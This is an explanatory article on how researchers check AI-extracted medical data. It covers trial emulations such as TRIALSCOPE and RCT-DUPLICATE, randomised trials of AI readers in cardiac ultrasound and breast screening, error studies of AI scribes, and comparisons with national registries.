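Doctors chose these treatments, so the groups differ in more than the drug. To adjust for this, researchers estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability that someone with the same age, stage of disease and other recorded characteristics would receive the new drug. They can then match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or give each patient a weight:

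weight = 1 / score for treated patients, and 1 / (1 − score) for the others

A treated patient with a score of 0.2 gets a weight of 5, because few patients like her are in the treated group. After weighting, the two groups should be similar in every characteristic used to calculate the score. They can still differ in anything the records omit, such as how frail a patient looked to the doctor.

Finally, the researchers compare their hazard ratio with the published one. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, they work with logarithms:

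z = (ln HR from records − ln HR from trial) / √(SE²records + SE²trial)

SE is the standard error, which readers can calculate from a published 95% confidence interval as (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92. If z lies between −1.96 and 1.96, there is no clear difference between the results.

### How often coded data reproduce a trial

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School, provides a baseline from before AI extraction. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's emulations of 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The claims contain codes for diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs, so nobody had to extract facts from notes. The team picked trials that seemed feasible to emulate, which required claims that showed the treatments, the outcome and the main entry criteria, and included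 enough patients to give at least the trial's statistical power. The researchers sought to balance the treatment groups on more than 100 patient characteristics and registered each plan before comparing outcomes.

| Emulations | Correlation with trial results | Estimate within the trial's margin of error | No clear difference by the z test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 (0.64–0.91) | 66% | 75% |
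| 16 that imitated the trial closely | 0.93 (0.79–0.97) | 88% | 88% |
| 16 that could not | 0.53 (0.00–0.83) | 50% | 69% |

Adjustment changed some of the results substantially. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. The claims data gave 0.57 before adjustment, which would have been a very large benefit, and 0.82 after.

The correlations are not very robust. Removing one or two outlying trials changed the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86, and the team devised the split into closer and looser emulations after seeing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a different Wang, found a similar pattern in a wider collection that includes RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, and 0.83 among the 62 closer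 ones.

Many of the mismatches in RCT-DUPLICATE probably had little to do with wrong data. In IMPACT, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but it was 1.13 in the claims data, so a helpful treatment appeared harmful. Patients had to stop their usual maintenance drugs when they joined the trial, which can itself cause flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care rarely stop their drugs this way. According to Wang, Tang and colleagues, a later analysis by Heyard and colleagues attributed a substantial part of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to patients stopping drugs when they joined a trial, to treatment that began in hospital, where claims do not record it, and to drug effects that appeared late.

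A large database can also give a precise but wrong answer. TECOS, the sitagliptin trial that two committees adjudicated, had a ratio of 0.98 (0.88–1.09) for its main outcome. The claims data gave 0.89 (0.86–0.91), which looks like a clear benefit. The comparison drugs in the claims were older and much cheaper, and Wang and Schneeweiss had expected differences in patients' wealth, which claims capture poorly, to distort the result. The trial and claims results still agree by the z test.

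Even with coded data, registered plans and hand-picked trials, about a quarter of the emulations failed to reproduce the trial result. Reviewers can recognise an AI extraction error only if they can distinguish its effect from these failures.

### TRIALSCOPE and nine lung cancer trials

In *TRIALSCOPE*, González, Ueno and colleagues (2025) applied the method to records that AI had helped to structure. Their system, from Microsoft and the American hospital network Providence, was also described in *NEJM AI*. They simulated 11 trials in advanced lung cancer using data from 18,038 patients who had received at least one of the drugs. Nine of the trials had a published hazard ratio for survival.

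The table's last column, calculated from the printed intervals, gives the smallest gap between the two ratios that the z test would have flagged. For example, 48% means that one ratio would have to be at least 1.48 times the other.

| Trial | Published hazard ratio | Simulated, with entry criteria | Simulated, without entry criteria | Smallest gap the test would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 54% |
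| CheckMate 017 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 53% |
| CheckMate 057 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 41% |
| CheckMate 078 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 52% |
| KEYNOTE-010 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 40% |
| KEYNOTE-024 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 48% |
| KEYNOTE-033 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 41% |
| LUX-Lung 6 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 70% |
| OAK | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 72% |

González and colleagues call all nine simulations statistically equivalent to the trials, though they describe the evidence for KEYNOTE-024 as weaker. In that trial, pembrolizumab cut the death rate by 37% (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% CI 0.47–0.86). The simulation found a 10% reduction (0.90, 0.70–1.16), with an interval that includes no reduction. On the log scale, the two ratios differ by 0.357. Their standard errors are 0.154 and 0.129, which combine to 0.201, so z is about 1.8 and the results pass as equivalent.

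This shows only that the two results are too imprecise for the test to distinguish them. Any simulated ratio between about 0.43 and 0.93 with the same precision would also have passed. The KEYNOTE-024 pair passed with entry criteria applied because the study had fewer patients. In the column without entry criteria, the ratio is again 0.90, but three times as many patients narrow the margin of error, so z rises to 2.1 and the pair fails.

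In a proper test of equivalence, researchers first decide how large a discrepancy they could tolerate, perhaps 20%, and then require the whole margin of error around the gap to lie within that limit. None of the nine simulations would meet this standard. KEYNOTE-010 comes closest, but its simulated ratio could still be anywhere from 29% below the trial's to 38% above it.

The published ratios are also similar to each other, which makes them easy to match. Eight of the nine simulated ratios fall within the corresponding trial's margin of error, but guessing 0.70 for every trial, without using the records, would also have matched eight.

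The nine tests also overlap. The three CheckMate trials all compared nivolumab with docetaxel, and before the entry criteria were applied, their cohorts each contained 491 or 492 control patients and 435 to 439 treated patients, so they evidently consist of almost the same people. The cohorts for KEYNOTE-010 and KEYNOTE-033 are also nearly identical in size. If the system had misread the records of patients on docetaxel, the error would have affected most of the table.

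CheckMate 017 shows what the method can catch. The simulated hazard ratio was 0.71 with the entry criteria, against 0.59 in the trial (z about 0.8), and 1.03 (0.87–1.20) without them (z about 3.3). González and colleagues state that only the simulations with entry criteria should be compared with the trials. But the simulation without them is a fair imitation of a gross error, in which a system fails to extract the facts behind the criteria and so includes everyone on the right drugs. A researcher would have noticed the error because a drug known to cut deaths by 41% appeared to have no effect.

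A partial failure would be harder to detect. If the system had included enough unsuitable patients to move the ratio from 0.71 to 0.80, the pair would still have passed. Even the total failure would often have gone undetected, because five of the nine simulations pass the z test with no entry criteria beyond the drugs and, where known, the course of treatment.

How well the comparison tests AI depends on which data the AI produced. In TRIALSCOPE, language models supplied the date of diagnosis and the tumour's site, type and stage. Older rule-based software extracted drugs, performance status (how well a patient copes with daily life) and PD-L1 (a tumour marker that guides immunotherapy) from the notes. Death dates came from hospital and social security records. Errors by the language models could therefore put the wrong people in the cohort, but could not add a false death or miss a real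 one.

In tests against a cancer registry, the models gave the correct tumour type in 81% of cases and the correct clinical stage in 86%. The system used coded values instead of the models' answers where it had them, so the final data probably had a smaller share of wrong entries. Still, nobody could have inferred an error rate of that size from nine matching hazard ratios.

### One trial in four other datasets

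KEYNOTE-189 found a large effect, so it is a more demanding test. *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* (2024) reports the emulation that Aetion registered, with 1,854 patients from 52 American health systems. *Oncology Trial Emulation Using Real-World Electronic Health Record Data* (Levy, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) gives the project's later results, which cover two record datasets. In *Real-World Emulation of Landmark Lung Cancer Trials*, Surovtsova, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used a German cancer registry to which hospitals and doctors must report in a standard form.

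| Source | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-189 itself | 0.49 (0.38–0.64) |
| 52 American health systems, 2024 | 0.95 (0.78–1.16) |
| Levy and colleagues, dataset 1 | 1.18 (0.95–1.44) |
| Levy and colleagues, dataset 2 | 0.89 (0.63–1.29) |
| German registry | 0.59 (0.52–0.62) |

In the 2024 study, a drug that halved the death rate in the trial seemed to have almost no effect. That gap is far larger than chance would explain (z is about 4). "Calibrating" in the title appears to mean judging the data source by the trial rather than correcting the estimate. The study reports the uncorrected result of 0.95.

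Under the registration, a failure to match counts as a sign that the data source is inadequate "for a range of possible reasons". Those reasons can be narrowed slightly by comparing survival in each group. After a year, 69% of patients on pembrolizumab were alive in the trial but 60% in the records, while the figure for patients on chemotherapy alone was 49% in the trial and 58% in the records. The two survival rates were closer together in the records, as they would be if the records often confused the two treatments. But if that were the only fault, about 45% of the patients in each group would have to belong in the other. A review of even 50 records would be likely to reveal extraction errors on that scale.

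Other factors must explain most of the gap. The study suggests differences in treatment and data capture, inaccurate diagnoses, doctors' selection of patients, and crossover, in which people who start on chemotherapy later receive immunotherapy. Crossover should affect progression-free survival less than deaths, because a cancer usually progresses before a patient switches. Dataset 2 of Levy and colleagues fits this explanation, with a ratio for progression-free survival of 0.64 against the trial's 0.52, a much closer match than for death. In dataset 1, the ratio for progression-free survival was 0.81, so crossover can't explain the whole gap.

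The German result is far nearer to the trial, and the researchers present it as support for careful emulation. Both groups in the registry did worse than those in the trial, with only 57% of patients on pembrolizumab and 42% of those on chemotherapy alone surviving a year, but the ratio between the groups was similar to the trial's. The adjustment covered few characteristics, mainly age, sex, performance status, stage and type of chemotherapy. Pembrolizumab became standard treatment during the study period, and some patients who did not get it may have been too ill for it, which would make the drug look better than it is.

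These studies did not set out to test AI extraction, so they don't establish whether it helps or harms. The spread from 0.59 to 1.18 does show how much the choice of dataset matters. If an AI system had extracted the data, critics could have blamed it for the mismatch in one of the American datasets, or its makers could have claimed the German result as a success.

### When two errors cancel out

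Suppose that in a trial, 40% of patients on the old drug and 28% of those on the new one die within a year, a risk ratio of 0.70. In ordinary practice, doctors prefer to give the new drug to fitter patients, so 24% of the people who actually receive it die, compared with 44% of the others. With perfect data, the unadjusted risk ratio would be 0.55.

Now suppose that an AI system extracts the treatments badly. One in five patients recorded as taking the new drug in fact took the old one, and the other way round. The recorded risks become:

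new drug: 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 44% = 28%

old drug: 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 24% = 40%

The emulation reproduces the trial's result exactly, even though a fifth of the patients are in the wrong group. If the team improved the extraction, the result would move away from the trial's, and they might conclude that the better system was worse. If they trusted the match and used the same data to study a drug that doctors give to fit and frail patients alike, the two errors would no longer cancel out, and the new drug's benefit would look too small.

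One choice in TRIALSCOPE could have hidden an error elsewhere. González and colleagues removed patients in the control group who took the trial drug during the simulated trial, and patients in the treated group who took the control drug. Patients have to live long enough to switch from chemotherapy to immunotherapy, so removing those who switched takes some of the longest survivors out of the control group and makes immunotherapy look better. Removing patients from the treated group has the opposite effect. The published ratios do not show which effect was larger, or whether it hid an error.

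In TRIALSCOPE, adjusting for differences between patients changed each of the nine ratios by at most 0.07. The paper reports that the adjustment moved the estimate towards the published result in eight trials, but the printed tables show only seven. The estimate for LUX-Lung 6 did not change, and the estimate for CheckMate 057 moved from 0.73, the trial's own value, to 0.80. The adjustment had little effect either because the patients in the two groups were already similar or because the important differences were not in the data. Schneider (2025), in a news article also titled *TRIALSCOPE*, reports an editorial in which Dahabreh and colleagues argue that the simulations did not do enough to address unmeasured differences.

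People can also produce a match without meaning to. An emulation involves many decisions that reasonable researchers could make either way, such as whether to keep patients with a missing test result or how long to follow them. Six yes-or-no decisions allow 64 different analyses. A researcher who knows that the trial found 0.49 will search hard for a mistake after getting 0.95, but will probably stop looking after getting 0.52. Each correction may be sensible, but mistakes that moved the result towards the trial's stay in. AI-extracted data gives the researcher another thing to adjust, because they can reword the instructions to the model and extract everything again.

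### When the results do not match

Any step in the process could explain the weak result for KEYNOTE-024. The trial admitted only patients whose tumours had a high level of PD-L1. TRIALSCOPE's software missed about 10% of the PD-L1 results in the notes and gave the others the date of the note instead of the date of the test. The trial also tested only first treatments for advanced disease, but the data did not show which course of treatment 90% of patients were receiving, and the researchers included these patients anyway. Alternatively, the data may have been good enough, but doctors at Providence may have given pembrolizumab to sicker patients than the trial had enrolled.

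The team can't tell from the hazard ratio alone which explanation is right. To find out, they could replace one AI-extracted variable at a time with values from human abstraction and repeat the emulation on the same patients. If correcting the PD-L1 results moved the ratio from 0.90 to 0.65, extraction was the problem. If the ratio stayed the same, they would have to look at the patients, the treatment or the design.

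Cancer also suits this approach because death is a clear outcome and usually has a reliable date. Schneider reports that Ouyang and Drazen, in a second editorial, question whether TRIALSCOPE would do as well for asthma or headache, where diagnosis and outcome depend more on judgment. In those diseases, the AI would often have to extract the outcome from the notes, so its errors could distort the hazard ratio more directly than in lung cancer. There may also be few trials available for comparison.

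### Making a match harder to achieve by accident

Emulating several trials helps if their results differ. A good set would include trials of drugs that failed, drugs that worked modestly and drugs that worked very well, so that neither a constant guess nor a constant bias could match every result. The trials should also involve different patients, so that errors that cancel out in one trial are less likely to cancel out in another.

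Fixing the analysis plan in advance limits how far researchers can adjust it towards the known result. The RCT-DUPLICATE team first checked whether each emulation was feasible, without splitting the outcomes by treatment, then publicly registered the full protocol before calculating the effect. Of the 49 studies that Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed, only 17 had a publicly registered protocol. For AI-extracted data, the plan would need to specify the model and its instructions as well as the statistical analysis.

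Registering a plan doesn't stop researchers from tuning an analysis to a result they already know, so the best test is to predict the result of a trial that has not yet reported. RCT-DUPLICATE included two such trials. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the analysis of claims data predicted a hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.79–1.05), and the trial later found 0.98 (0.84–1.14). For PRONOUNCE, which compared prostate cancer drugs, the prediction was 1.35 (0.94–1.93) and the result was 1.28 (0.59–2.79). CAROLINA is the better evidence because PRONOUNCE's confidence interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it.

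TRIALSCOPE also has tests for cases with no trial to compare with. González and colleagues used them on EMPHASIS, a lung cancer trial that stopped because too few patients enrolled, and obtained a ratio of 0.76 (0.61–0.95). They checked, for example, whether the effect vanished when they shuffled the treatments at random, and whether the average stayed the same in smaller samples of the patients. These two tests can expose an unstable analysis, but a systematic extraction error would pass both. Shuffling the treatments removes any link between the errors and the treatment along with any real effect, and a smaller sample contains the same proportion of errors.

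Control outcomes are better suited to finding such errors. A negative-control outcome is one that the drug cannot plausibly affect, so its hazard ratio should be about 1. If it isn't, something other than the drug differs between the groups. Wang and Schneeweiss used pneumonia admissions as a negative control for several heart drugs. In their emulation of TRITON-TIMI 38, which compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, the pneumonia ratio was 0.83 (0.73–0.95), so patients on the newer drug may have been healthier to begin with. They also used outcomes that a drug is known to affect, such as genital infections, which one group of diabetes drugs makes more common. Of 35 control outcomes in the project, 83% came out as expected. Most of the emulations with a failed control still agreed well with their trials on the main result, so that agreement did not rule out bias.

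When AI extracts the data, the same system should extract the control outcome from the same notes. In the earlier example of a useless drug, the AI found 80% of heart attacks in the control arm but only 60% in the treated arm. If it missed hip fractures in the same proportions and recorded no false ones, the drug would appear to prevent a quarter of them, which would be implausible. Researchers would need enough fractures to distinguish this difference from chance. With 100 real fractures in each arm, the AI would record 80 and 60, which could be chance. With 200, it would record 160 and 120, a difference that chance would seldom produce.

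*Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies in observational healthcare data* uses many control outcomes to estimate a study's systematic error. Researchers can then shift the main estimate and widen its confidence interval to account for that error. This works only if the errors in the controls resemble those in the main outcome. A language model may be less likely to record a heart attack when the note names a heart drug, but record broken hips equally well with or without the drug's name. The estimated ratio for fractures would then be 1, and the false benefit for the heart would remain.

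## Trials that randomise who reads the data, the AI or a person

A trial emulation can fail for many reasons unrelated to AI, often because doctors gave the two treatments to different kinds of patients. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each scan or patient to an AI system or a person, then comparing the two groups' results. A clear difference must then come from who read the data.

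Randomising whether the AI or a person reads a scan first lets researchers compare what happens afterwards, including whether the doctor corrects the reading and whether a missed disease appears later. In a clinic, a doctor usually sees the first reading before signing the report, and the patient is then treated or sent home based on that one report. To measure accuracy alone, researchers could have both the AI and a person read every scan.

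### A blinded trial of heart ultrasound

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) reported EchoNet-RCT, which they believe was the first blinded randomised trial of AI in cardiology. It tested measurements of ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Normally a sonographer, an ultrasound specialist, traces the outline of the chamber, software calculates the ejection fraction from the tracing, and a cardiologist checks and adjusts it.

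The team used 3,495 scans from 2019. The AI drew the first outline on 1,740 of them and a sonographer on the other 1,755. A cardiologist then reviewed the scan and outline, without knowing whether the AI or a sonographer had drawn it, and decided the final value. The AI could have measured every heartbeat, but the team had it outline only one, as the sonographers did, so that the cardiologists could not recognise its work.

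Without blinding, a cardiologist who distrusted AI might have corrected its outlines more often than necessary. To test the blinding, the team asked the cardiologists to guess whether AI or a person had drawn each outline. They guessed correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index is the share of correct guesses in a group minus the share of wrong ones, so it is 0 if the guesses are no better than chance and 1 if everyone is right. It was 0.075 in one group and 0.088 in the other, and researchers usually accept values between −0.2 and 0.2.

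The cardiologists changed the first value by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the scans read by the AI and 27.2% of those read by sonographers. They moved it across 35%, a threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, in 1.3% of the AI group and 3.1% of the sonographer group. The AI model is now several years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the trial is still a good example of what this design can measure.

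### The pull of the first answer

EchoNet-RCT counted an error by the first reader only if the cardiologist changed the value. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, a habit called anchoring. In the AI group, the final values differed by an average of 2.8 points from the AI's and 6.3 points from those cardiologists had reported for the same scans in 2019. In the sonographer group, the averages were 3.8 and 7.2. He et al. regard this contrast as a sign of anchoring. Separate readings by cardiologists differed by six or seven points, so some of the close agreement with the first reading probably arose because the cardiologists had seen it.

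Suppose the AI overestimated ejection fraction by 4 points in people with thick heart walls. A cardiologist would probably accept many of these values, because 4 points is within the usual variation between readers. The trial would record no substantial changes, and the final data would contain the same error for nearly all of these patients.

The 2019 values provide better evidence for the AI because they predate the trial, so the AI's outlines could not have influenced them. The AI group still did better, but by a smaller margin. The final value was more than 5 points from the 2019 value in 50.1% of the AI's scans and 54.5% of the sonographers'. The AI therefore made readings somewhat more consistent, although the 2019 values may be wrong too.

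Researchers can avoid anchoring by having people answer before they see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's risk scores. Mammograms with high scores went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had selected them.

### Breast cancers that appear after a clear scan

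The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the high-risk mammograms, and one read the others. The researchers waited to see which women developed cancer instead of relying on a later reader's judgement. Because radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, the trial compared AI-supported screening with standard screening rather than an AI alone with a person.

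The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these tumours were already visible on the mammogram. A woman who later finds a lump is likely to see a doctor whatever the screening report said, and further tests can establish whether she has cancer. Researchers have to wait for this result, but it does not come from either group's reading of the mammogram. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI's first analysis, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.1 without. That analysis could not show how many cancers each method had missed.

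Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines these results with the later detection rates cited in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
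|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening may therefore lead to anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The team had designed the trial to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse, and the result was narrowly within that limit. Lund University announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is more than the trial established.

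The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were found at screening. The rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 265 without. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would have risen to about 78%, so most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The position paper considers this unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. The number of interval cancers is still the stricter test, because finding harmless tumours does not reduce it.

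Some interval cancers are not visible on the screening mammogram, so missing them is not a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and found nothing in the other 82, even in hindsight. Tumours that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both arms of a randomised trial, so they do not favour either method, but they make a difference in reading harder to detect. If the Swiss proportion applied to MASAI's standard group, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers would have been visible. Detecting half of those at screening would lower the total by only about 16%, which a trial of this size could not reliably distinguish from no change.

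### Errors that these trials leave hidden

A randomised trial measures the difference between groups, so errors that both methods make equally often do not affect that difference. If the AI and the radiologists miss the same faint tumours, the resulting interval cancers appear in both groups. Missed tumours that grow slowly may not appear in either group until after follow-up ends.

MRI is more sensitive than mammography and can find some missed cancers sooner. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, which enrolled women whose mammograms radiologists had judged clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The trial randomly assigned these women to receive an MRI scan or not. The scans could reveal cancers that the radiologists had missed, but not those that the AI had also scored as low-risk, because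 the trial did not invite women with low scores.

Errors in small groups of patients are also easy to miss. Suppose the AI does badly on a kind of breast tissue found in 1% of women. Each arm of MASAI would include about 530 of these women, with roughly one interval cancer expected among them. If there were three instead, the difference could easily be due to chance. In EchoNet-RCT, cardiologists corrected the AI's assessments by about 1 point less, on average, than the sonographers', but among Black patients the difference was only 0.08 points. With about 240 scans in each group, the margin of error ran from a 1.2-point advantage for the AI to a 1.1-point disadvantage, so the trial could not show whether the AI helped these patients less.

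EchoNet-RCT also excluded 274 scans because the sonographers could not trace the heart on them. A research team that ran the same AI on a whole hospital archive would get values for such scans too, and the trial provides no evidence about how accurate those values would be.

### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record, where researchers may later extract data from it. Recent randomised trials have mainly measured whether these tools help doctors.

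*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which 238 physicians received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product, Nabla, or neither. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. The evidence on accuracy came from a survey in which physicians using either product said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant errors. According to the trade magazine 24x7, these were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. The survey would not include errors the physicians did not notice.

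*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) presents a trial of 66 practitioners at outpatient clinics of UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The trial mainly measured burnout and professional fulfilment, but the team also scored 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. A language model apparently gave the scores, and the presentation does not explain what the model compared the notes with. If it had only the finished note, it could detect a contradiction but not a plausible false statement.

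Professional coders in the UW Health trial also checked whether the diagnosis codes used for billing matched the notes. Notes drafted with AI scored 6.87 out of 10, and other notes scored 5.94. This kind of check can find real faults. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that, before the trial, a change to the note template cut coding accuracy from 79% to 35% until the team redesigned the template and trained its users. But the check misses errors in the note itself, because a note that wrongly says a patient has diabetes still matches a bill that includes the code for diabetes.

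Studies that examine the drafts more directly have found frequent errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed 356 draft notes on their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and in 5.3% an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The physicians usually reviewed the drafts on the same day, but they relied on memory and may have forgotten some of what the AI left out.

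Of the 960 pilot notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged from the draft. If those notes had serious errors as often as the rest, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have gone into the record with a serious error because nobody edited them. The total number of notes that kept a serious error could be lower, because doctors may have left good drafts alone, or higher, because a doctor can edit a note and still miss its worst mistake.

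Transcripts allow a stricter check of an AI scribe's notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 emergency visits in Melbourne. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts, and 722 of them (83%) contained information that the scribe had left out even though it was in the transcript. The study can't show how many omissions the doctors missed, because it started from the changes they made.

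Comparisons with notes written by people have given mixed results. In the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged consultations. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the clinicians higher in all five cases. The largest gap, 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, was for a patient with back pain, according to The Hospitalist. Nobody had corrected the AI's drafts, which a doctor should do in practice. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI-drafted notes scored higher overall than clinicians' notes on the same appointments, but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The sample was too small for that difference to mean much, but the result shows why an overall quality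 score is a poor guide for researchers, since a well-organised note can still record the wrong treatment.

### Why a wrong note passes every later check

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an error reported in a preprint by Fox and colleagues, who tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one staged consultation, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

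If a doctor had signed that note for a real patient, a study of thumb splints would have counted the patient as treated. Abstractors and an extraction system would both have recorded the splint, just as they both repeat errors in notes that doctors write themselves. Automated rules would not have flagged a splint for a sore wrist. The scribe's mistake, unlike a single doctor's, can recur in the notes of every doctor who uses the scribe.

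These errors can also differ between the groups in a study. Physicians in the trial of DAX and Nabla used their scribe in about a third of visits. If they used it mostly for simple visits, or if clinics that prefer a certain drug adopted scribes earlier, the notes on treated and untreated patients would contain different errors. A scribe that recorded minor symptoms more fully than busy doctors do could make a drug appear to cause those symptoms.

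Researchers could find errors in an AI scribe's notes by comparing them with recordings of the consultations or with pharmacy records of the drugs supplied. A trial could record every consultation, randomise which ones the scribe documents, and have reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings without knowing which notes the AI drafted. Hospitals would have to keep the recordings until the reviewers had finished.

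Even a recording is not always enough to check an AI scribe's notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, including eight of the ten errors in translating what the patient had said. The other carried over 12, including all ten. A reviewer who understood only the interpreter's English would have judged the notes of what the patient said to be correct.

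## Comparing AI-collected data with public databases and official statistics

Almost any research team can compare its AI-collected data with existing figures, whereas few can record every consultation or randomise who reads each scan. The easiest comparison uses only totals and proportions. Researchers learn more by running the AI system on public records that experts have already labelled, which shows which records it gets wrong, although the patients are not their own. They learn most by linking their own patients' records to an independent source, such as a death register or a cancer registry, and comparing the AI-collected data with that source person by person.

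### Totals and distributions

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied patients who had breast cancer surgery at five South Korean hospitals in 2019. Surgeons extracted data on 1,366 cases by hand, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted data on 1,734. The team compared both datasets with the national registry's data on 9,447 patients.

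| Share of patients | AI-made data | Manual review | National registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Stage I | 44.6% | 36.3% | 42.5% |
| Stage II | 31.6% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
| Stage III | 8.3% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No lymph node surgery in the armpit | 19.4% | 11.2% | 8.2% |

The cancer stages in the AI's data were closer to the national figures than those the surgeons had collected manually. But when four surgeons checked 50 cases from each dataset, they found 90.8% of the AI's entries correct and 100% of the manual ones, so a comparison of stages alone would have favoured the less accurate dataset. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the checkers compared the manual data with the full hospital record and the AI's data only with the extract it had received. The AI had also left the stage blank in 12.2% of cases, compared with 3.1% for manual review.

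The last row of the table does point to a fault. The share of patients without armpit surgery was more than twice as high in the AI-collected data as in the national data, an excess of about 185 people. Kang and colleagues found that the AI tended to capture only one operation per patient and failed to combine the data for 122 of the 260 patients who had several. If a surgeon removed the tumour first and the lymph nodes later, the AI could miss the second operation. Even if it missed armpit surgery in all 122 patients, about a third of the excess would remain unexplained. Some of the excess may be real, since the share in the manually collected data was also above the national figure.

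### Why matching totals prove little

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cancer patients, and the cancer has spread in 1,000 of them. An AI system with a sensitivity of 73% finds 730 of these patients and misses 270. If its specificity is 97%, it also wrongly marks 3% of the other 9,000 patients, or 270 people. It therefore reports the correct total of 1,000 patients with metastases, even though it missed 27% of the real cases and the cancer has not spread in 27% of the patients it marked.

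The total is right whenever the missed cases equal the false ones. If p is the true share of patients with metastases, this happens when:

p × (1 − sensitivity) = (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Many combinations of sensitivity and specificity satisfy this equation. A much better system, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 99%, would also report 10%, and a program that ignored the records and marked one patient in ten at random would report 10% too.

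Researchers can make an accidental match less likely by comparing groups with different true shares. The next table shows what the system with 73% sensitivity and 97% specificity would report in four such groups.

| True share with metastases | Share the AI reports |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 31% |

A hospital would probably notice this pattern if it compared its figures with a registry's separately for each type of tumour. The comparison would also expose the random program, which would report 10% for every type. The pattern also shows how data with a correct total can still distort a study's results. If metastases occurred in 5% of patients on one drug and 10% on another, the true risk ratio would be 0.50, but the AI-made data would give 0.65.

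### Surgisphere and the hydroxychloroquine study

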